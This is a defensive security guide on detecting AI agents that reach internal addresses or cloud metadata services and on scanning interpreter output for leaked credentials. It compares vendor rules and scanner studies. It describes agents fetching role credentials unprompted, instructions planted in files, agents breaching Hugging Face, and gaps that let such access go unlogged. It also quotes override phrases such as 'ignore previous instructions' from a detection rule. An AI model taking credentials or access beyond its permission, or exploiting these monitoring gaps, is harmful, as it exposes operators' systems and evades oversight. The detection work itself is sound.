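The objection is harder to answer when another company hosts the agent. A customer usually can't install a sensor on the provider's machines and has to rely on the telemetry the provider offers. Google gives customers its findings from inside the runtime, but not the process data for runs where it found nothing. AWS network records leave out traffic to the instance metadata service, so a customer with no host telemetry from the interpreter may have no record outside the agent's logs that a script requested the role's credentials. The cloud audit log could show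 a later call that used them, but until then the script in the tool arguments may be the only evidence.

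## Detecting access to internal addresses

A detection rule for internal addresses can match either an address written in the agent's records or a connection that the agent's machine made. A script may never contact an address that appears in it, and a connection record rarely shows why the machine connected. The choice is harder than usual for internal addresses because agents routinely contact some of them and people often mention them without contacting anything.

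### Why text search fails in both directions

An IPv4 address is four numbers from 0 to 255 separated by dots. Some software version numbers have the same form, so a search for addresses in the tool arguments can match them by mistake. The search can also miss real destinations, because programs usually refer to servers by name. The four invented examples below show both problems.

| Code in the tool arguments | Search for internal addresses | What the machine contacts |
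| --- | --- | --- |
| `install("report-tools==10.4.0.2")` | Match | A public package server |
| `# never call 169.254.169.254` | Match | Nothing |
| `get("http://billing-db/costs")` | No match | 10.0.12.7, an internal database |
| `open_bucket("billing-files")` | No match | The metadata service, through a library |

The rule would lose precision by matching the version number and the comment, and recall by missing the host name and the library call. Adding well-known names to the search helps a little. Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting metadata server access issues* shows the name `metadata.google.internal` resolving to 169.254.169.254, and a rule can look for both. But a company may have thousands of internal names, and an ordinary-looking public name can point to an internal address.

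Connection records solve these four cases, but they omit calls that the agent's software rejected, and some connections never appear in network logs. It is better to decide from the connection record when one exists, and to use the text to explain the connection or replace a missing record.

### Address ranges

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) coordinates the allocation of internet addresses and publishes lists of the ranges that have special purposes. IANA's *IPv4 Special-Purpose Address Space* (2009), last updated in October 2025, covers the older four-number addresses. IANA (2006) keeps a separate registry for IPv6, which uses longer addresses written in hexadecimal. These are the ranges that matter most for an agent:

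| Type | IPv4 | IPv6 | What it serves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private | 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16 | none | Servers inside an organisation's network |
| Unique local | none | fc00::/7 | The IPv6 counterpart of the private ranges |
| Loopback | 127.0.0.0/8 | ::1/128 | The machine itself |
| Link-local | 169.254.0.0/16 | fe80::/10 | Machines and services on the same network link |
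| Shared | 100.64.0.0/10 | none | Networks inside internet providers and some cloud platforms |
| This network, unspecified | 0.0.0.0/8 | ::/128 | The local machine or network, before it has an address |

The number after the slash is how many leading bits all addresses in the range share. The range 10.0.0.0/8 therefore contains every address that begins with 10, but 172.16.0.0/12 runs only from 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255. A text pattern that matched everything beginning with 172 would flag many public addresses as internal.

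The registries also have a column for whether an address is globally reachable, meaning that routers may forward traffic for it beyond one organisation's network. Some ranges marked "False" are not internal, such as 192.0.2.0/24, which IANA reserves for documentation. Treating every "False" range as internal would be simpler, but agents copy sample code from documentation, so a rule applied to tool arguments would raise false alarms for these addresses.

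The column can also mislead in the opposite direction, because an organisation can use ordinary public addresses for servers that only its staff may reach. No registry can identify these addresses, so the operator has to add them.

### Cloud platforms' own addresses

Cloud platforms provide services to their customers' machines at fixed addresses, mostly inside the special ranges. The metadata service is the most sensitive of these. Google Cloud's *About VM metadata* warns that any process able to query it can read all its values, including private keys the operator has stored there. Access to the service can therefore expose more than the credentials of an execution role.

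| Platform | Address | Service | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | 169.254.169.254 | Metadata | Link-local |
| AWS | 169.254.170.2 | Metadata for container tasks | Link-local |
| AWS | fd00:ec2::254 | Metadata over IPv6 | Unique local |
| Google Cloud | 169.254.169.254 | Metadata | Link-local |
| Google Cloud | fd20:ce::254 | Metadata on IPv6-only machines | Unique local |
| Azure | 169.254.169.254 | Metadata | Link-local |
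| Azure | 168.63.129.16 | Name lookups, address assignment, health checks | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | 100.100.100.200 | Metadata | Shared |

None of the IPv4 addresses in this table is in the three private ranges. A rule limited to those ranges would cover a company's databases and internal websites but miss the metadata service on all four platforms. Some software libraries include a test for private addresses, and a defender should try such a test on the addresses in this table before relying on it.

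AWS (2021) extended its metadata, time and name-lookup services to IPv6, using unique local addresses, so a rule that tests only IPv4 addresses would miss connections to those services over IPv6.

Azure's 168.63.129.16 is outside every range in the IANA table because it is a public address. Microsoft's *What is IP address 168.63.129.16?* explains that customers may choose any address space for their private networks, so the platform needs a unique public address for its own services. A rule has to list this address explicitly.

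### Why network records miss the metadata service

AWS's flow logs and traffic mirroring both omit requests to the metadata service. The other large platforms have a similar gap because the requests never reach equipment elsewhere on the network. According to Google Cloud, a metadata request and its response never leave the physical computer that runs the virtual machine. Microsoft's *Azure fabric communication IPs* reports the same for Azure, where the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, intercepts the request and answers it locally.

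Proxy logs usually don't record requests to the metadata address either. A proxy is a server that makes web requests for other machines, and many companies send all their outbound traffic through one. But AWS tells customers who use a proxy to exclude the metadata address from it, and Microsoft warns that proxies can't reach Azure's metadata address.

A host sensor can still record the connection unless someone has configured it to ignore the address. Microsoft's page on virtual desktops, where blocking these services causes faults, advises operators to make sure that security tools don't "block or inspect traffic" to the services. An operator who runs agents on such desktops and follows this advice could lose the only record of the connection. The operator could instead let the sensor log the connection without interfering with it, and test that the log entry appears.

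AWS flow logs also omit name lookups sent to AWS's own name server, though they record traffic to a name server that the customer runs. AWS's list of omitted traffic gives only the IPv4 address of the metadata service, so operators who have turned on the IPv6 address should check whether their flow logs show traffic to it.

### Building the rule

The rule below combines the tool log with any host, firewall and proxy records the operator has for the same run. It is pseudocode, so a defender would have to translate it into their SIEM's query language.

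```
for each tool call:

    # Extract the destinations
    named     = URLs, host names and addresses in the arguments
    contacted = destinations in the host, firewall and proxy records

    for each destination in named or contacted:

        # Parse the destination
        host, port = parse(destination)

        # Resolve names
        if host is a name:
            addresses = answers that the agent's machine received
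        else:
            addresses = [standard_form(host)]

        # Test range membership
        internal = addresses in INTERNAL_RANGES
                   or in PLATFORM_ADDRESSES

        # Subtract approved destinations for this agent
        for each address in internal:
            if APPROVED[agent] includes (address, port):
                if address is not a metadata address
                   or the arguments do not name it:
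                    remove address from internal

        # Set the severity
        if internal is empty:                    no alert
        else if credentials came back:           High
        else if the machine connected:           Medium
        else if a control blocked the attempt:   Medium
        else:                                    Low
```

A tool that fetches web pages takes the URL as an argument, so the destination is easy to extract. For a code interpreter, the rule has to search the code for anything that could be a URL, host name or address. The search can be broad because later steps discard most of the wrong matches. However, a version number that looks like a private address will pass the range test and produce a Low alert unless the rule ignores text that clearly belongs to an installation command.

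Parsing turns each match into a host and a port, the number that identifies a service on that host. An address can have several notations, and much software accepts more than one, so the rule should use an established address parser to convert every address to a standard form before comparing it with the ranges. Some IPv6 formats contain an IPv4 address, which the rule should extract and test too.

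The most reliable way to resolve a name, or find the addresses it points to, is to use a log of the lookup answers that the agent's machine received. The rule should test every address in those answers. The SIEM shouldn't look the name up itself when the rule runs, perhaps ten minutes after the tool call, because the answer may have changed by then. A company's internal name server may also give the agent a different answer from the one the SIEM would get. If no log exists, the rule can compare the name with the company's internal domains and the platforms' published metadata names, but it will miss public names that point to internal addresses.

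Each agent should have its own approved list instead of sharing one across the company. The finance agent may need the billing database, while a customer support agent probably doesn't. Listing ports as well as addresses makes the list narrower. For example, Microsoft's *Azure IP address 168.63.129.16 overview* lists ports 80 and 32526 for the software that reports the machine's status and port 53 for name lookups. An Azure virtual machine normally contacts 168.63.129.16, so an alert on every contact would be useless. If the host sensor also records which program made the connection, the operator can approve the platform's own software without approving the agent's code.

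The metadata service needs special treatment because an agent with an execution role has to contact it. AWS and Alibaba Cloud both describe fetching temporary credentials from it as normal use by applications. The program's name doesn't distinguish a routine fetch from a suspicious one, because a library runs inside the same process as the script that uses it. The best available clue is in the tool arguments. A script that uses a library normally has no reason to contain the metadata address, so the rule no longer treats the access as approved when the address appears in the arguments.

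In the cost-report run, the rule raises a High alert because the script contains 169.254.169.254, the host sensor confirms the connection and the interpreter output contains a key. In an ordinary run, a library fetches the same credentials to open the billing files, but the rule raises no alert because the script doesn't contain the address. If a script requests `http://billing-db/costs`, the rule finds 10.0.12.7 in the name-lookup log and raises a Medium alert unless the operator has approved that database for the agent.

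This exception also covers a script that obtains credentials through a library and then prints them, because the connection looks the same as approved use. Only a rule that searches the interpreter output can detect the printed credentials.

### Logging approved and blocked destinations in the agent's software

This rule is easier to run if the agent software logs destinations in a separate field. *BekchiAI* (Toruk, 2026) describes a monitoring platform that logs tool calls, attempts to open a URL and policy denials as separate events. The URL event records the host, the status and whether the host is on an approved list, so a defender wouldn't have to extract that information from code.

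Toruk's URL event includes a host but no resolved address, so a hostname that points to an internal server could still go unnoticed. The platform also builds its set of trusted hosts partly from the agent's own plan. If a planted instruction caused the model to include an internal host in that plan, the platform could treat the host as trusted. For internal addresses, the operator should write the approved list and keep the agent from changing it.

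The denial event also needs confirmation. The platform creates it after receiving a report of activity that matches a blocking policy, and by then the request may have already left the machine. Toruk describes the result as an audit of prevented actions, but also states that the platform can't control an agent that can't reach its control channel. Before classifying an attempt as blocked, an analyst should check for a firewall or host record showing that the connection failed.

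### Redirects and proxies

A web server can respond to a request with a redirect to a different address, which most clients then fetch automatically. If an agent's web tool requests a public page and the server redirects it to an internal address, the tool arguments contain only the public address. Checking the address before the request would also miss the internal address, unless the tool repeats the check for every redirect.

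To catch redirects to internal addresses, the log should record every destination the tool contacts, with the same call identifier, and the rule should check each one. A host sensor can help by recording the connections separately. An alert from a redirect should show both the public and the internal address, because the analyst will find the cause at the public site.

When an agent uses a proxy, the host records a connection to the proxy, which probably has a private address, instead of to the site the agent requested. Without an exception for the proxy, the rule would raise an alert for almost every web request. With the exception, the operator must apply the rule to the proxy's log to find the real destinations. The operator must also match each log entry to an agent, for instance by giving each agent its own proxy login.

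According to AWS, when traffic passes through an intermediate network interface, the usual destination field in a flow log shows that interface's private address instead of the final destination. The `pkt-dstaddr` field keeps the original destination, but operators can't add it to an existing flow log, so they have to create a new one. The field doesn't reveal destinations behind an ordinary web proxy, because the agent addresses its traffic to the proxy itself.

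### Elastic's rule for prompts

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata* is a published rule that searches text. It runs every ten minutes on the logs of agents hosted by AgentCore and reads only the prompt that a caller sent to the agent. It raises an alert if the prompt contains any of the following:

- an AWS metadata address, or part of a path used to request metadata or credentials
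- the name of an AWS access key or secret key setting
- a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" or "developer mode", together with a word or phrase that suggests an attempt to get secrets or send data out

Elastic rates a match High, with a risk score of 73. It argues that people rarely have a legitimate reason to ask an agent for metadata credentials, so the request is a sign of an attack even when the model refuses it. The match gives defenders early warning, because someone whose request fails on one agent may try another that can run code. Defenders can use the log entry to find the session where the attempt began.

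The rule is also easy to run because it needs no host sensor or record of tool calls. However, the operator has to collect the prompts, and would have to add the metadata addresses in the table above to cover agents on other platforms.

A prompt can match the rule even when the user has no hostile intent. A developer who asks where to set `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` would trigger a High alert. So would a user who writes "ignore previous instructions and keep the summary under 500 tokens", because the rule treats "token" as a possible secret. Elastic acknowledges that security tests and documentation can match, and tells analysts to read the prompt and exclude approved testers.

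The more serious gap is that the rule misses an agent that contacts the metadata service unprompted. In the cost report, the employee asked for a table of costs by team. Nothing in that prompt matches, and the rule doesn't read the script the model wrote afterwards. It would also miss an instruction planted in a billing file, because the file reaches the model as a tool result rather than as part of the prompt. Elastic's investigation guide tells analysts to check what tools the agent has and whether anyone used its role outside the runtime, but they see that guidance only after a prompt has matched.

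### Google's metadata finding

Google's detector for service account tokens (temporary credentials for a cloud identity) responds to the agent's action rather than the user's request. If the finance agent ran on Google's platform, the detector could catch the cost-report script regardless of what the employee had typed.

Google Cloud rates the finding Low by default, which makes sense for a single token request because ordinary software makes the same request. The detector's name, "Anomalous Access", suggests that it is meant to exclude routine requests, but Google doesn't document what makes a request anomalous.

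It is also unclear whether an alert means the agent obtained a token. The page for the finding refers to attempts, while Google Cloud's overview of its agent detectors describes an agent that "fetched" a token. Analysts have to read the linked log entry to find out. The detector relies on the agent's own logs, so a request that isn't recorded there might not raise an alert.

The finding covers only tokens from the metadata server, so an agent that queries an internal database without permission won't trigger it. Google has a separate Low-severity detector for port scanning, in which a program tries many addresses or ports to see which respond. A security team that reviews only Medium and High alerts could miss a correct alert about a stolen token if it is rated Low.

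| Situation | Elastic's prompt rule | Google's metadata finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user mentions the metadata address and the agent does nothing | High alert | No alert expected |
| A user asks for credentials and the agent fetches them | High alert if the wording matches | Low alert if the logs show the request |
| The agent fetches credentials unprompted | No alert | Low alert if the logs show the request |
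| The agent contacts an internal database | No alert unless the prompt also matches | No alert |

### Severity levels

Elastic and Google rate different events, so their ratings don't directly contradict each other. Elastic rates a request that few users have reason to make, while Google rates an action that a lot of legitimate software performs. But an operator with agents on both platforms would get a strange order of priorities, because a question that an agent refused to answer would be rated High and a token that an agent obtained without being asked would be rated Low.

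Severity should reflect both how likely an event is to be an attack and how much harm it could do. The following levels apply after the rule has removed approved destinations:

| Event | Severity | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mention: the address appears in a prompt or in code, with no sign of a connection | Low | Keep it for context and review repeated mentions by the same user or agent |
| Blocked attempt: a control stopped the connection | Medium | Find what caused the attempt and check for later ones that succeeded |
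| Connection: the machine reached the address, with no sign that credentials came back | Medium | Identify the service and confirm whether the agent needs it |
| Connection that returned credentials | High | Restrict the role or replace the credential, then look for later use |

Blocked attempts and completed connections have the same level for different reasons. A block prevents immediate harm but shows that the agent tried to do something its operator had forbidden. A later attempt may also succeed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face failed in their early requests to the cloud metadata service but later obtained credentials from it. A completed connection could do more damage, but it is often a new data source that someone forgot to approve.

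Elastic's argument for rating mentions as High is strongest when the prompt explicitly asks for credentials. An operator could raise such prompts to Medium, particularly for an agent that can run code, and leave prompts that only mention an address at Low. The rule for connections would still raise a separate, higher alert if the agent carried out the request.

It is often hard to tell whether the metadata service returned credentials, because it also returns harmless details such as the machine's region, and a connection record doesn't show which item the program requested. A credential in the interpreter output confirms that it did. If the output is missing but the script requested a credentials path and the tool call succeeded, it is safer to assume that the service returned the credentials.

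On a provider's machine, where the customer has no host sensor, the pseudocode would rate even a successful request as a mention. To avoid this, the operator can count a successful tool call as a connection if its code clearly requests an internal address. This will sometimes count a failed request as a connection, because a script can handle the failure and still finish successfully.

The role's permissions should also affect the level. Credentials that can read a company's stored passwords are more urgent than credentials that can read one folder of public reports. An operator can raise the level by one for any connection to the metadata service from an agent with a powerful role.

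### Data that would settle the severity levels

These levels are judgements, as are the vendors' defaults. Elastic's rule page and Google's documentation give no figures for how often their alerts turn out to be attacks. An operator could test the levels by keeping tool logs and host records for a few months and having analysts label each event as an attack, a security test, troubleshooting or routine work.

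The value of alerting on mentions depends on how often a connection follows in the same session. If one in three prompts asking for credentials led to a connection, Elastic's High rating would be reasonable, because responding to the prompt could prevent the theft. If only one in a thousand did, the connection alert would catch nearly the same incidents with far less work. Similarly, the value of alerting on blocked attempts depends on how often the same agent later reaches the address another way.

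For connections to the metadata service, the operator would need to know how often the script named the address, how often credentials appeared in the output, and how often someone then used them outside the runtime. The rule's exception assumes that an explicit address in the code separates suspicious requests from routine ones, and these figures would show whether it does.

If analysts review 50 alerts and find no attacks, up to about 6% of such alerts could still be attacks, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 alerts with no attacks, that limit falls to about 1%. Few companies will see enough real attacks to compare all four kinds of event, so vendors that collect alerts from many customers are better placed to publish these figures. Companies can stage attacks to test whether a rule raises an alert, but not to measure how common real attacks are.

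## Detecting credential-like strings in interpreter output

If the operator stores interpreter output, searching it can find printed keys that a rule based on network destinations misses. But a pattern for one kind of key misses most other secrets. Widening it to match any long random string also picks up file hashes, identifiers and encoded images, so the defender has to decide how broad the pattern can be before false matches make the real ones too hard to find.

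Printing is a common way for agents to expose credentials. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines third-party add-ons for agents, called skills, and reports 520 with credential-leak problems. Printed debug messages accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities.

### Moving Elastic's patterns from the prompt to the output

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Containing Credentials* is a good starting point because its patterns are narrow. It raises a High alert when a prompt contains any of the following:

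- `AKIA` or `ASIA` followed by 16 capital letters or digits, which is the form of an AWS key identifier
- `ABSK` or `bedrock-api-key-` followed by at least 20 more characters, which are the two forms of a Bedrock API key
- the header line of a private key in PEM, a common text format for keys

The rule searches only the caller's prompt, so it would raise no alert in the cost report. The same patterns would match `ASIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE` if the defender applied them to the `output` field of the tool record.

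When a key appears in interpreter output, the agent's code obtained it, so the analyst has to find the script and restrict the role it used. A key in a prompt usually came from a person or an application that pasted it in, so the analyst instead contacts the sender and replaces the key.

Interpreter output is noisier than prompts because scripts print whole files, package lists and test results. For example, an agent that analyses cloud audit logs could print thousands of AWS key identifiers but no secrets, since CloudTrail entries can include the identifier of the key used for each call.

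### Published rules that search model or tool text

A rule written to search prompts in logged model requests may also find a key printed by the interpreter, because interpreter output is part of the next request. Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Claude Sensitive Data in Prompts* searches the text of requests to Claude models on Bedrock. In *Using Splunk to Monitor AWS Bedrock Claude Security*, Soto reports that this rule found database passwords, API tokens and AWS keys in a production environment. They came from command output and shell history that agents had passed back to the model, not from people pasting them in by accident.

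The Splunk query searches only one position in the request, so it may miss tool results that an agent framework stores elsewhere. A defender should run a script that prints a fake key and check that the query finds it.

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Prompt or Completion Containing Credentials* (July 2026) searches both requests and the model's replies, and adds patterns for GitHub and GitLab tokens. However, its query covers only two Bedrock operations, Converse and ConverseStream. According to Soto, Claude Code and many agent frameworks commonly use another, InvokeModelWithResponseStream, so the rule would miss those calls.

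Microsoft Defender has a Medium-severity alert for credentials in the replies of AI models on Azure. The alert can show the application, the user's prompt, the reply and the type of credential exposed. It works for catching a chatbot that repeats a secret to a user. In the cost report, the model's answer was an ordinary table, so the alert would probably have nothing to match.

| Rule | Text it searches | Would it find the key in the cost report? |
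| --- | --- | --- |
| Elastic, AgentCore prompts | The caller's prompt | No |
| Elastic, Bedrock prompts and completions | Requests and replies for two operations | Only if the agent uses those operations and the logged request includes tool results |
| Splunk, Claude prompts | Text blocks in requests | Only if the tool result is in a text block that the query reads |
| Microsoft Defender | The model's replies | Probably not |

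Elastic assigns High severity to a key in a caller's prompt and Medium to a key in a model's request or reply. High seems right for interpreter output that includes the secret, because the agent has shown that it can obtain working credentials.

### Fixed prefixes

Many companies begin their keys with a fixed string, which makes them easy to recognise. Frichette's *IAM ID Identifiers* lists the prefixes AWS uses. `AKIA` marks an access key, `ASIA` marks a temporary key, and `AROA` marks a role identifier, which nobody can use to log in.

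Patterns that look for a credential's fixed prefix produce few false matches. Elastic's AWS pattern, for example, would match by chance about once in 80 billion characters of random Base64, an encoding that represents any data with 64 printable characters and that scripts often use to print images. In random Base32, a similar encoding that uses only capital letters and six digits, it would match about twice in every million characters, because it also accepts matches inside longer strings. Splunk's version requires the key to stand alone, which removes nearly all of these matches.

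A prefix can't show whether a key works. AWS documentation uses `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE` as a sample identifier, which matches the pattern for real keys but isn't live. Elastic lists documentation keys as a known cause of false alarms. The operator can exclude the exact sample values, but the exclusion should remove only the matching string, not the whole output, because a script may print a sample key and a real one together.

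The secret in AWS's sample pair, `wJalrXUtnFEMI/K7MDENG/bPxRfiCYEXAMPLEKEY`, has 40 characters and no prefix, so none of Elastic's patterns match it. The rule detects the identifier, which is harmless alone, so it catches a leaked secret only when the script prints the identifier too. A script that printed only an ordinary password would also raise no alert.

Small details of a pattern also affect whether it detects a key. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated keys from 24 of a scanner's rules and placed them in different surroundings, such as a quoted setting, a web address and a line of JSON, with 120 samples for each combination of rule and surroundings. The correct rule matched at least 99.76% of the time in ten kinds of surroundings, but only 52.33% of the time when the key ended in a hyphen.

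The scanner missed some keys because its regular expression used a word-boundary marker, which doesn't treat a hyphen as part of a word. Under Mishra's assumptions about how SendGrid, an email service, generates its keys, the scanner would silently miss one in 64 of them. Mishra's corrected pattern restored full detection without adding false alarms on real code. Gitleaks, a widely used open-source scanner, had a different fault. It accepted only certain characters after a key, so it missed six of the nine credential types it could otherwise detect whenever other characters followed.

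Copying a pattern between SIEMs can introduce similar faults. In *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, Maiorano (2026) tested rules for detecting harmful prompts on 50 examples. The rules matched 30 in a test program but only 15 in OpenSearch, a search system that can serve as a SIEM. Maiorano attributes the drop to a compatibility fix that removed the word-boundary markers. These rules didn't search for keys, but a defender who moves key patterns to another system should repeat the tests there.

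### Field names that occur together

Software usually prints credentials with labels. In AWS's settings files, the labels are `aws_access_key_id`, `aws_secret_access_key` and `aws_session_token`. The metadata service's reply uses `AccessKeyId`, `SecretAccessKey` and `Token`. A rule can use these names to find a secret that has no recognisable form of its own:

```
(SecretAccessKey|aws_secret_access_key)["']?\s*[:=]\s*["']?[A-Za-z0-9/+=]{40}
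```

This pattern matches either name followed by a colon or equals sign and 40 characters of the kind AWS secrets contain. It allows quotation marks because programs often print JSON. It matches the sample secret in the cost report, which the prefix patterns missed.

Requiring the identifier and the secret to appear near each other makes the rule more precise. It would not flag an agent that prints identifiers from an audit log, but would still flag the script in the cost report. TruffleHog, another open-source scanner, uses this kind of co-occurrence logic, according to Mishra.

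Searching for credential names next to their values fails when a script prints a value without its name, or prints a table whose header is many lines above the values. It also doesn't prevent false alarms from documentation, which contains the same names with sample values.

A defender can widen the method by searching for general names such as `password` or `api_key`. Splunk's rule does this, but it would match the phrase `password: required` in a help page and miss some real passwords in interpreter output. The pattern requires a separator immediately after the name and an unquoted value, so it misses JSON, which puts quotation marks around both the name and the value. It also misses names with a prefix, such as `DB_PASSWORD`, which are common in environment variables. JSON and prefixed names each need their own patterns and tests.

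Dropping the names is riskier. Trellix's *Amazon Web Services Keys* includes a pattern that accepts any 40-character string of letters, digits and a few symbols as a possible AWS secret, with no further validation. It would find the sample secret without a label, but it would also match every SHA-1 hash, a 40-character fingerprint the version-control program Git uses to identify each saved change. A coding agent that printed a project's history could produce hundreds of matches.

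Trellix's pattern also has word-boundary markers at both ends, like those that caused the misses in Mishra's study. If AWS chooses each character of a secret at random from 64 symbols, about 6% of secrets would begin or end with a slash or plus sign. The pattern is too broad, and it would also usually miss these secrets.

### Randomness

Computers generate most keys at random, so a scanner can search for strings that look random whatever their prefix or label. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, which depends on how evenly a string uses different characters. For each distinct character, *p* is the share of the string that it makes up. The entropy, in bits per character, is:

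H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The sum includes each distinct character once. For a string of *n* characters, the score ranges from 0, when every character is the same, to log₂ *n*, when no character repeats.

In AWS's sample secret, E appears five times and M three times. X, K, P, Y and the slash each appear twice, and 22 other characters appear once:

| Characters | Share of the string | Contribution to H |
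| --- | --- | --- |
| E | 5/40 | 0.375 |
| M | 3/40 | 0.280 |
| X, K, P, Y and / | 2/40 each | 1.080 in total |
| The other 22 | 1/40 each | 2.927 in total |
| All | 1 | 4.66 |

A rule with a threshold of 4.5 would therefore flag the sample secret. It scores slightly lower than most real secrets would because it ends in "EXAMPLEKEY". A random 40-character string drawn from 64 symbols typically scores about 4.8.

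However, a threshold of 4.5 excludes two large groups of secrets. The rule misses all hexadecimal keys, because hexadecimal text uses only 16 symbols and can't score above log₂ 16, or 4, at any length. It also misses every string of 22 characters or fewer, because a 22-character string can score at most log₂ 22, or 4.46. That includes most passwords people choose and every 20-character AWS key identifier, such as the one in the cost report, which scores 3.58.

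A threshold low enough to catch hexadecimal keys also flags hexadecimal hashes. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) describes a scanner for web traffic whose default threshold is 3.5. The SHA-1 hash of an empty file, `da39a3ee5e6b4b0d3255bfef95601890afd80709`, scores 3.74. No threshold can separate a random hexadecimal key from a hash of the same length, because both have the same distribution of characters. The scanner therefore combines the score with other checks, such as whether the name beside a value suggests a secret.

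Entropy also does not depend on the order of characters. The alphabet from a to z scores 4.70, more than the sample secret, although it is clearly not a key. A long file path or an encoded chart can also score high, because the score measures the variety of characters.

Scanners written for source code may not score the right text in interpreter output. The entropy check of the scanner in Mishra's study considers only strings in quotation marks. Programmers put text values in quotation marks in source code, but scripts often print keys without them, so an operator would have to change how the scanner selects strings before using it on interpreter output.

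### Checking whether a key is live

A live check sends the credential to the service that issued it and records whether the service accepts it. SailPoint, which makes identity-security software, lists authentication against the API as its way of validating AWS keys. Acceptance shows that the key worked at that moment, which no other method can show. A live check would also rule out AWS's sample keys immediately.

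A rejection is harder to interpret. Someone may have used the key after the script printed it but before it expired. The output may include only part of the credential, such as a temporary AWS key without its session token. A company can also restrict a key to certain network addresses, so the service might refuse a request from the scanner but accept one from the agent's machine.

Live checks also have operational drawbacks. The scanner needs outbound network access, which Mishra's test environment lacked, so Mishra turned off TruffleHog's verification. The scanner also handles working secrets, so it has to be protected too. Testing a password against an internal database may lock the account after several failures.

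Testing a key leaves a record in the cloud audit log and can trigger an alert. For example, Elastic's rule for stolen execution-role credentials could flag a scanner that tested a key from an AgentCore role by calling a service the role had never used. The operator should run checks from a known address and record each one, so that analysts can recognise them in the log.

The legal limits on testing a key depend on who owns it. Laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibit unauthorised access to computers. A company can authorise tests of its own keys, but an agent may print a key that belongs to a customer, a supplier or a stranger, as when OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face users' credentials on the internet. Finding a key doesn't give the company permission to use it, and even a login that reads no data could count as unauthorised access.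 Automatic checks should test only keys that the company can identify as its own. For any other key, it is safer to tell the owner or the issuer.

In the cost report, a live check would add little, because the key came straight from the metadata service and wouldn't expire for hours. Responders should assume the key works and restrict the role.

The table below compares the four methods on text that a script might print. The password is invented.

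| Printed text | Prefix | Field names | Entropy above 4.5 | Live check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS sample identifier, alone | Match | No match | No (3.68) | Not possible without the secret |
| AWS sample secret, with its label | No match | Match | Yes (4.66) | Not possible without the identifier |
| AWS sample secret, alone | No match | No match | Yes (4.66) | Not possible without the identifier |
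| SHA-1 hash of an empty file | No match | No match | No (3.74) | Nothing to test |
| `password=Billing-2026!` | No match | Match with general names | No (3.24) | Only if the script shows which system uses it |

### What recent scanner studies measured

Two studies from 2026 give both precision and recall for named scanners.

Gorijala tested nine scanners on 198 values from the JavaScript of 56 web applications. An AI model extracted most of the values, a model from another company checked them, and an analyst added some that the models had missed. Each scanner ran with its default settings.

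*IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied issue reports, in which developers describe software faults. These reports are closer to interpreter output because they mix ordinary writing with logs, code and settings. The researchers collected 54,148 candidate strings with 761 patterns, and annotators labelled 5,881 of them as real secrets. The researchers then trained CodeBERT, a small language model for code, to classify each candidate from the 200 characters around it.

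| Study and text | Tool | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gorijala, JavaScript | SecretSifter | 86.8% | 79.8% |
| | TruffleHog | 89.9% | 35.9% |
| | SecretFinder | 4.3% | 31.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, issue reports | The 761 patterns alone | 6.8% | 100% |
| | TruffleHog | 55.39% | 93.94% |
| | Gitleaks | 49.10% | 90.20% |
| | CodeBERT classifier | 92.49% | 92.91% |
| Rahman and colleagues, 178 real repositories | CodeBERT classifier | 50.98% | 86.67% |

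TruffleHog's recall was 35.9% in one study and 93.94% in the other. The studies may have used different versions, but the gap more likely comes from the kinds of secrets they tested. Gorijala's set had many Microsoft Azure keys, which lack a distinctive form, and 37 encrypted blocks that only SecretSifter could decrypt. An operator can't assume either figure would hold for an agent's output.

Overly broad patterns can produce many false matches without finding more credentials. SecretFinder found 63 of the 198 values but also reported 1,402 strings that weren't credentials, while TruffleHog found 71 values with only eight false matches. Gorijala attributes SecretFinder's false matches to its general patterns for identifiers, hexadecimal text and Base64, which matched the fingerprints that web-development tools put in file names.

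The researchers used the 761 patterns to collect the data, so the 100% recall doesn't account for secrets that the patterns missed. The reported precision of 6.8% is also uncertain, because the dataset's totals imply about 11%, but either figure means that roughly nine in ten matches were false positives.

The classifier's results are more encouraging, but its precision fell from 92.49% to 50.98% on real repositories. Real secrets are probably rarer there than in a dataset built around them, and they could be similarly rare in interpreter output.

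Both teams built one of the tools they tested. Gorijala acknowledges that when he developed SecretSifter, he knew the types of credentials in the organisation that supplied the data. When he gave four competing tools six extra patterns, the best of them did about as well as SecretSifter on unencrypted text. The definition of a secret also varied. His test set includes 40 application identifiers and addresses that aren't secret by themselves, whereas a companion study, *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), leaves public Azure identifiers out of its recall figures.

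*Argus* (2025) reports 370 false positives from TruffleHog and 635 from Gitleaks on ten popular code repositories. It found that most of TruffleHog's came from a few rules, so an operator may be able to remove many of them by correcting or disabling those rules. Mishra, who wrote the scanner used in the hyphen test, ran it on 292,527 lines of open-source code, and all ten of its findings were false positives.

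None of these studies measured interpreter output. According to *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025), only one public benchmark existed for credentials in source code. Printed output differs from source code in the ways described above, so operators will have to label a sample of their own agents' output to find out how well a scanner works on it.

### Hashes, test fixtures and encoded output

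Hashes are the easiest false matches to reduce. Common types are 32, 40 or 64 hexadecimal characters long, and the programs that print them usually add a label such as `commit` or `sha256`. A rule can ignore hexadecimal strings with such a label, but it shouldn't ignore every hexadecimal string of those lengths, because some services issue keys in the same form.

Test fixtures are sample data for testing software, and they often contain fake keys. A coding agent may print these keys when a test fails. The operator can exclude only the fake values on an approved list. Excluding every file in a test folder is riskier, since developers sometimes put a working key there to make a test pass. Rahman and colleagues' classifier uses the surrounding text to recognise placeholders and redacted values.

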